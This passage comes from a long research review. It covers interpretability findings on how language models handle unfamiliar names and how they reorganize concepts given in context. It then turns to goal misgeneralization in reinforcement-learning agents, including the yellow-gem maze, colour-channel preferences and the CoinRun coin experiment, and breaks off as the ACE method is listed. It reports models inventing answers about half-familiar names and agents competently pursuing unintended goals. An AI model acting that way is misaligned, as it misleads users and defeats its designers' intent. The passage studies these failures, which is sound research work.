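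This effect was more reliable in some models than in others. Ferrando and colleagues compared the top unknown-name feature with ten random features added at the same strength. The unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random features in Gemma 2 2B, all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, and only one in Gemma 2 9B.

### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a possible source of the unknown-name signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The Anthropic researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million interpretable features. They traced which features activated or suppressed one another on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the same features in the real model.

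One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the chat format, the model continued a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball", a plausible guess. In the chat format, it apologized and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. The traced mechanism has three parts:

1. Features for the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about.
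2. A personal name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model can answer.

The model therefore declines to answer by default, and a familiar name switches this default off. Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate the "known answer" features. The default stays on for Batkin, whose name activates no such features.

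The interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

But activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

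### A misfire on a half-familiar name

If familiarity with a name switches off the default refusal, the model may answer even when it lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer.

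A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let k be the strength of the "known" features and c the strength of the "can't answer" features, with:

c = max(0, 5 − k)

Suppose that the model declines whenever c is above 2.

| Question | k | c | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 6 | 0 | Correct answer |
| Karpathy's paper | 4 | 1 | Invented answer |
| Batson's paper | 0 | 5 | Declines |

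In the real model, several "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. In the example, halving k for Karpathy raises c from 1 to 3, which has the same effect.

The model makes this mistake because it uses familiarity with a name in place of knowledge of a fact. Image classifiers can similarly fail to detect a novel object when a familiar one is beside it.

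### Novelty or missing recall?

A feature that activates on unknown names could be responding to their absence from training or to the model's failure to recall facts about them. The experiments with players, films, cities and songs can't fully separate these explanations, because names were labeled known or unknown based on what the model could recall. Every name in the main dataset has a Wikidata entry, so many of the "unknown" names probably appeared in the training data.

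The order of the layers is evidence against the simplest form of the recall explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, features separate known from unknown names by about layer 9, while the two heads that Ferrando and colleagues examined most closely retrieve facts in layers 18 and 20. The features therefore can't depend on whether those heads retrieve anything. They could still reflect an earlier stage of recall, since early layers also gather information about a name.

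Karpathy's case separates familiarity from recall more directly. The "known" features were active even though the model could not name a correct paper. They responded to a familiar name rather than to whether the model could recall the answer.

A third possibility is that the features merely track how predictable the text is, since famous names are easier to predict than obscure ones. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations between feature activation and token probability of at most 0.067, which they call negligible. But these features are rarely active, which keeps the correlation low even if they do track predictability. A feature that is simply on or off and is active on 0.6% of tokens would have a correlation of only about 0.08 if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than average. The known-name feature of Gemma 2 2B, with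 a correlation of 0.067, may therefore be related to predictability. The model's unknown-name feature had a correlation of zero, which is better evidence against this explanation.

Overall, the evidence fits a lack of familiarity better than either novelty or failed recall. This is close to the familiarity hypothesis for image classifiers, which holds that they detect novel objects by the absence of familiar features. Similarly, the "unknown name" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active unless familiar features suppress them.

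Unlike an ordinary image classifier, the language model turns this absence into an active signal. An image classifier gains little from doing so, since every training image belongs to a known class. Text about obscure people probably continues differently from text about famous ones, so a model that predicts the next word may benefit from distinguishing them.

The unknown-name feature responds to all unfamiliar names, whether they belong to a player or a city, so it does not distinguish them. It resembles a single region for unfamiliar things more than a separate place for each new concept, although the names still differ in their tokens.

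A model can also claim to know a name despite an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Another feature, found in the chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B, predicted mistakes somewhat better. It responds to text about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activation just before an answer separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

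These experiments used new members of familiar types, and the questions often stated the type, as in "the player Wilson Brown". An unknown player is therefore more like a new breed of dog than a new kind of animal. Ferrando and colleagues also tried sentences about invented things, including an alloy called Quixium and a plant called Glibberthorn, and concluded that the features are very general, but alloys and plants are familiar types too.

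The models are also old, and newer ones may handle unfamiliar names differently. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku all date from 2024, though later work on invented facts still uses them. For example, in *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built their detector of false statements on Gemma 2 9B.

### Familiar words in an unfamiliar graph

Researchers have tested newer models on a different kind of novelty, in which the words are familiar but the relations between them are new. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list of words by moving from each word to a random neighbour, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list but not the grid. To continue the list correctly, the model had to predict a neighbour of the last word.

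For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the activations over its recent occurrences, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list grew, the 16 points formed a grid. In another test, the researchers placed the words on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were still close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26.

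A quantity called the Dirichlet energy measures how closely the activations follow the graph. If h_i is the average activation vector of word i, and A_ij is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, the energy is:

E = sum over all pairs i, j of A_ij · ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

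Relations a language model learned in training can persist beside new ones given in context. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. When Park and colleagues arranged the days on a ring in a different order, the usual weekly circle still appeared in the two directions with the most variation. The new ring appeared in the next two, and with enough context the model predicted neighbours on the new ring well.

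This new structure differs from the cluster that zebra images form in an image network, because the model rearranges concepts it already has rather than forming a new one. The change lasts only while the prompt is in context, since the weights stay the same.

### A grid from copying

The grid in the activations may be a by-product of copying. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), Arditi points out that a model can solve the task simply by copying earlier word pairs. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model predicts "bird" after "apple". Two kinds of attention head do this copying. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activations, and induction heads use it to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word.

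Arditi switched off the heads of each kind that showed the copying pattern most strongly and measured the total probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to valid neighbours.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
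| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 |

Removing the top 32 induction heads made the predictions much worse but left the grid visible, so the grid alone is not enough to solve the task. The grid lost its shape when the top 32 previous-token heads were removed.

A small example shows how these heads could create such a pattern. Suppose four words, A, B, C and D, stand in a line and have perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the squared distance between any two is 2. Now add to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, as previous-token heads roughly do over a long list. The squared distance from A is then 0.5 to B, 2.5 to C and 4 to D. These distances follow the order of the line, although the calculation doesn't involve inferring that the words form a line. Arditi applied the same averaging to 16 random vectors and obtained a clear four-by-four grid.

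This explanation is also incomplete. It doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the list. Real heads also transform the information they move, whereas the example adds it unchanged.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that language models use copying and structural inference together. They mixed lists from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the mix was equal, the grid and the ring appeared in separate directions of the activations. The researchers would expect pure copying to produce one blended shape instead.

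They also took the activations at the last word of a grid list and inserted them into a ring list that ended with the same word. In late layers, this shifted the model's predictions towards grid neighbours, including pairs that never occurred in the ring list. But the grid list may have contained those pairs, so the late-layer activations may already have held an answer copied from it.

In their measurements, a normalized version of the Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the structure forms, rose from 0.785 for a short ring list to 0.828 for a long one.

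### Using the new relations

A stronger test is whether a model can use the new relations for something other than continuing the list. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found the same reorganization in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. After the list, the researchers gave each model examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word.

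The models were right about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid and generally less often on the larger one. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models were right more than 75% of the time on the smaller grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues describe the new representations as largely "inert", meaning they are present but hardly affect the answer.

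They also tested GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, leading models of 2025 that reason in text before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were almost always right when given the coordinates.

Worked examples can help a model use the structure. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with its own list of words and a different arrangement on the graph. This improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, including the newer Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Examples from a differently shaped graph also helped.

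In the Qwen3 models, a simple classifier could recover which words were neighbours in the graph from the activations about equally well with and without worked examples. But the examples moved this information into different directions of the activations, where it had more influence on the answer. When Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions that carried the graph, the probability of the correct answer fell more than when they removed unrelated ones, and this difference was larger with worked examples. They describe the model's use of the graph as still partial, and attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely words.

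## Agents offered objects they were never trained to seek

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Researchers can then offer it unfamiliar objects and count how often it goes to each one. These choices show how far the learned goal extends to new objects, but they are only indirect evidence of how the network represents them.

### A formal definition

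An agent may earn little reward in a new environment because it has lost its skills or because it uses them for the wrong purpose. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers only the second case. It compares two explanations of a trajectory (the record of what happens in one episode). The first is that an agent produced the trajectory by pursuing some reward function, and the second is that a "device" with no goal produced it by following a fixed rule from inputs to actions.

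*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) introduced the distinction between agents and devices, which depends on which description predicts a system more simply. A falling stone is easiest to predict as a device, using Newton's laws. Treating a strong go-playing network as a device would mean listing a huge number of weights, so it is easier to predict as an agent that tries to win. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the device description "heat when it is cold" and the agent description "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

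The definition averages over all candidate reward functions R and all candidate devices d, with prior weights η:

p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) exceeds p_device(τ) on average.

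Langosco and colleagues checked this definition by constructing four kinds of trajectory on a 20-by-20 grid, with the accessible squares as candidate goals. In the table, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean more probable trajectories. The last column gives the probability that an agent produced the trajectory, assuming both explanations were equally likely beforehand.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
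|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the second row is goal misgeneralization, because it combines goal-directed behaviour with low reward. This was easy to check because the researchers wrote the four behaviours themselves and the list of possible goals was short. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. In their experiments with trained networks, they instead named a plausible unintended goal and showed that the behaviour fitted it.

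Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. If it is not, they call the result a capability failure. Their definition does not require the network to contain an internal representation of a goal.

Goal misgeneralization can occur when training gives an agent no reason to learn the intended goal rather than a similar one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides training environments into those where pursuing the wrong goal lowers reward and those where it does not. Suppose the total reward in any environment lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal lowers it in 1% of environments. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 reward on average, and ordinary training may never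 correct such a small loss. The paper's theorem proves only that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely.

### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The line was always yellow, so "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" earned the same reward. When they put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem).

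The agent's behaviour is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted it to seek lines, but correct generalization if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things. Nothing in its training favoured either interpretation.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent sometimes cannot detect the objects in this test, because the software shrinks each picture of the maze from 512 to 64 pixels across before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking erased the red line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When the agent cannot detect the line, its choice of the gem is not a preference for colour over shape and, by Shah and colleagues' definition, is arguably not goal misgeneralization either.

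A rough calculation suggests that the missing lines do not fully explain the result. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, the agent goes to whichever one remains, and it is equally likely to reach either if both vanish. An agent with no preference would take the gem about 65% of the time, and one that always preferred the gem would take it about 85% of the time. The observed 89% is much closer to the second figure. However, the objects that survived the shrinking were only one to four coloured pixels in size, so the agent had very little information about their shape.

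### Which colour channel the agent uses

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, five squares wide, in which both objects were always visible and had clear shapes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line.

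Their proposed explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. The table shows what appears in the red and green grids on a black background. None of these objects appears in the blue grid.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
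| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red or the green colour channel. An agent that uses only the green channel receives no signal from a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem instead and seems to choose by colour. But a green line gives the same agent exactly the signal it was trained on, so it prefers that line to the gem and seems to choose by shape. An agent that uses only the red channel prefers the red line to the gem, and the gem to the green line.

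To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. Offered a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Preference for one colour channel over the other therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both colour and shape.

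Another result does not fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains any signal. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that channel, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

The random seed can also produce rare behaviour. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Researchers who test only one trained agent could easily miss such behaviour or mistake it for typical.

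### Preferences among 24 objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's whole training history affects its choices. Their agents moved through mazes of eight by eight squares, each drawn at 16 by 16 pixels. The goal object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible goals. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

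The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, using all eight red and black objects, which produced 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least some stages. Each stage lasted three million steps.

For the tests, the researchers added objects that were green, circular or shaped like a hollow diamond. No training goal had any of these features, although some distractors were green. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 episodes, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

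They first asked whether an agent's choices were coherent. If they are, a single score V for each object should predict all of them, as chess ratings predict the results of games:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

For example, if A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 points more than C, the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

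Training did not require this coherence, because it rewarded each agent for reaching one object at a time and never for ranking 24 of them. But an agent's choices can be coherent without anything like a concept of the goal. An agent that always went to whichever object covered more pixels would also pass the test.

To compare features, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape usually affected the choices more than colour did. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the weakest effect of any colour, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

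An agent's earlier goal still affected its preferences after it was trained on a new one. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red even more, but developed a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training could make a large difference when the two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

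### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from its list of training goals. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the real network with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each of its two features and a 0 elsewhere. Its value is:

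v = φ · (S · w)

The matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns to pursue each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. When the agent faces objects a and b, the predicted probability that it reaches a first is:

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object. For each training stage, the model adjusts w in small steps to increase this quantity:

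J = P(goal) + τ · H

H is the entropy of the choice between reaching the goal and not reaching it, and τ is its weight (a constant here, not a trajectory). The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

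If all values start at zero, training on a goal g gives another object x the value:

v(x) = (1/τ) · M(x, g) / M(g, g)

M, which is S multiplied by its transpose, measures how similarly two objects affect training. With the published figures, M is 12.57 for a red cross with itself, 7.87 for a blue cross with a red cross, and 3.66 for a red diamond with a red cross. Training on a red cross therefore gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red diamond a value of 0.42. When the simulated agent is offered these two objects, it chooses the blue cross 49% of the time, the red diamond 31% and neither 20%.

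The same formula explains why a shared feature weakens later learning. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red. The second stage only has to raise this value to 1.43, so the change in w is 58% as large as it would be if training started from zero, and crosses gain correspondingly less value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a sound learns little about a light that later accompanies the sound.

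The next table shows the share of pairs for which the full model and simpler versions of it predicted the preferred object, again leaving out near-ties. For the last column, Brown and Young removed the episodes where the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest.

| Model | Including "neither" | Two objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 87.10% | 78.58% |
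| No effects between features | 84.16% | 75.26% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.28% | 71.69% |

The accuracy in the last column is probably lower because rescaling can turn a small difference into a large one. If an agent reaches one object in 3% of episodes and the other in 1%, the rescaled shares are 75% and 25%.

These figures describe the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but overfitting is unlikely to explain them. The model has only 57 parameters for all 298 agents, and its average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 on held-out training histories, compared with 0.368 for blind guessing. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

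The comparison supports the finding that early goals persist, since ignoring the first stage lowers accuracy by about ten points. It gives little support for the claim that order matters, since accounting for order raises accuracy by less than one point.

The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories serve the same purpose as repeated runs. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results make it risky to draw strong conclusions from a single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond. All the agents also used the same network type and training algorithm.

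### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The agents that preferred the yellow gem seem to contradict Brown and Young's finding that shape matters more. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

- **Visibility.** In the original yellow gem test, the objects were at most a few pixels in size, so colour survived the shrinking much better than shape did. Brown and Young's objects had up to 256 pixels each.
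- **Colour channels.** A yellow goal gives a network two channels to choose from, and a red line appears in only one of them. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use a single channel, so the same accident cannot happen. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on a red line, the clear preference for colour disappeared.
- **The particular shapes.** In Brown and Young's fitted model, crosses, rings and pluses had stronger effects than any colour, but diamonds had weaker effects than red or blue. A preference for shape over colour therefore depends on which shape and which colour the experiment compares.
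- **The measure.** The yellow gem test made the agent choose between the right colour and the right shape. Brown and Young averaged over many objects, most of which shared neither feature with the goal.

Most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the simplified maze, where the shapes were clear, so visibility can't fully explain their choice.

Brown and Young attribute their result to a general tendency of convolutional networks to favour shape. They cite work such as *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), in which simple networks developed a preference for shape after training on relatively few categories. But other experiments with convolutional networks found the opposite. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained three kinds of network on images where colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted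 the label perfectly, and all three relied mainly on colour.

The training data can also affect which object an agent chooses. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) taught agents words for objects in a simulated room. One made-up word, "dax", always referred to a black pencil. They then gave the instruction "dax" and offered a choice such as a blue pencil or a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour, while those that had learned twenty shape words and no colour words tended to choose by shape.

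These results suggest that agents do not always generalize by colour or always by shape. None of the maze studies varied the differences between the two setups one at a time, so the relative importance of each difference is unknown.

### From representation to goal

The three responses described for classifiers suggest three predictions about agents. This inference combines the classifier experiments with how a policy works, and none of these studies tested it as a whole. An agent's network computes actions from its features, so two images with the same features lead to the same action probabilities.

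Assimilation predicts that if the features for a new object match those for the training goal, the agent should approach the object with all the skill it learned for reaching the goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition describes this competent pursuit of the wrong thing.

If the new object produces only weak activation, the agent should act much as it does when no goal is in sight. Because the walls and corridors are still familiar, it might search the maze efficiently or go to a place where the goal used to be, rather than act randomly or repeat the same action.

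If a new object has its own region in feature space, training does not determine whether the agent's goal extends to the object, because it never rewarded or penalized any action there. The agent could approach the object, ignore it or avoid it, and two agents with the same training record could differ. In an intermediate case, the features distinguish the new object from the goal but the policy ignores the difference, so the agent behaves as it would if the features had assimilated the object to the goal.

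The experiments test the first prediction best. The green line on a black background is nearly a controlled test, because it is identical to the yellow line in the green channel. An agent that relies on that channel should pursue the green line, and the choices of 100 agents partly support this.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze, and found that 11 of the 128 channels at a point halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. They then replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The most probable action at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese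 was in the same place.

Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer often sent the agent to a spot with no cheese. This is strong evidence that the agent's pursuit depends on an internal signal and that a false signal can redirect its navigation. But the agent sometimes ignored the false signal, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. And because the agent was trained to seek cheese, the experiment did not test whether an unfamiliar object produces the same signal.

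There is less evidence for the second prediction. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects invisible, some agents still reached one in 38 steps on average, while a random agent takes about 96. These agents apparently had a useful way of searching that did not depend on detecting a goal. Brown and Young's agents did not pursue most of the 24 objects, as weak activation would predict, but an agent could also ignore an object that its network represents strongly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state in CoinRun, a video game covered in the next section, does not represent the coin at all.

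No experiment here tests the third prediction. The differences between random seeds could come from an undetermined goal or from different choices of colour channel. Brown and Young offered objects with features that never belonged to a goal, and their model predicts choices among these objects too. But they fitted the model to choices that included such objects, so its success does not show that training on the other objects determined how the goal would extend to these.

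An agent's preferences are evidence about its behaviour, but they do not directly show how its network represents objects. An agent may choose a yellow gem because its network represents the gem much like a yellow line, or because its network distinguishes the two but its policy responds only to yellow. The ten numbers in Brown and Young's model cannot settle which explanation is correct, because the researchers inferred them from choices rather than measuring them inside a network.

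*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal. The internal activity contained a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. A similar study of unfamiliar objects could measure how close their feature vectors are to those of the training goal, then check whether this distance predicts which objects the agent pursues.

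## Extending a concept on purpose: the CoinRun experiment

The maze agents in the previous section extended their goals to new objects in ways that no designer had chosen. The AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman want agents to extend their goals deliberately, by working out which goals fit their training and then pursuing the one the designers meant. They and their colleagues tested this on CoinRun, a simple video game in which agents had learned the wrong goal.

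### Splintering and extrapolation

Most everyday concepts rest on a group of features that usually occur together. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because lasting unresponsiveness and brain decay went with it. Heart transplants made it possible for a patient's heart to stop without the other two. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and therefore arrests transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

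Model splintering is their term for this kind of change, in which features that used to occur together no longer do and a concept no longer clearly applies. If the concept is part of a goal or reward, they call it value splintering. For example, a system rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings might tamper with the sensors, so that the readings no longer reflect the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

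The remedy, concept extrapolation, should keep as much of a concept's old meaning as possible, as doctors did when they adopted brain death as the definition of death. Value extrapolation does the same for a goal.

Some concepts have one obvious extension and others have several. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that a car painted a new colour is plainly still a car. But the old idea of temperature led to two concepts, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

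### Two classifiers from one set of photographs

Training data can be consistent with several ways of extending even a simple concept to new inputs. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier can then label every picture correctly by using either the animal or the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to introduce DivDis, a method that learns both rules and then chooses between them.

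In a real case, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a thin drain used to treat the condition. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share the same features. It needs labelled training images and also unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will work. The loss has three parts:

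L = classification loss + λ₁ · I + λ₂ · R

The first part makes every head classify the labelled images correctly. The second, I, is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. If p(a, b) is the share of images to which the first head gives label a and the second gives label b, then:

I = sum over all a, b of p(a, b) · log(p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)))

Mutual information is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on half of these, and their mutual information is 0. If both heads classify by animal, it is 0.69.

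Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because a head could contradict the other on every unlabelled image while using exactly the same features. I is also 0.69 in that case, so the loss discourages it too. The third part, R, keeps a head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, which stops the head from giving all the unlabelled images the same label.

To choose a head, DivDis finds the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, asks a person to label them, and keeps the head with the most correct answers. In the cow example, one labelled photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. In tests where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, DivDis did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128 labels.

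The method depends heavily on the unlabelled images. If 90% of them showed the usual pairing of animal and background, the mutual information I between the animal head and the background head would be 0.37. The loss would then penalize the pair of heads it should find.

On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong described a related case in which the features that matter depend on the unlabelled images. He considered images that each show the same handwritten digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a classifier could use any single stroke of either. If the unlabelled images pair a 0 with a 1, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits, but if they mix the left and right halves of digits, other features matter.

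DivDis also assumes that the new setting contains the known classes in different proportions or combinations. Both heads would have to classify a photograph of a zebra as "cow" or "camel".

### A coin at the right end of every level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

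The agent consisted of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Across 950 game images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall". So a critic with the correct goal might not be enough to give the actor that goal.

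When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to seek it in the new levels, and doing so in more of the training levels helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level during training, and their agent learned to seek it wherever it was. They illustrate this with hand-picked videos.

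Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze. As the researchers enlarged the area where the cheese could appear during training, the agents got better at finding it elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

### The ACE agent

Randomizing the coin works only if designers foresee that its position matters. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the goal after training, without any reward information from the new levels. Their method is ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and the agent goes through five steps:

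1. Train on levels with the coin at the right end, and record which situations earn a reward. Each record contains the last two game images, which show how the agent is moving, and a grey bar that encodes its action.
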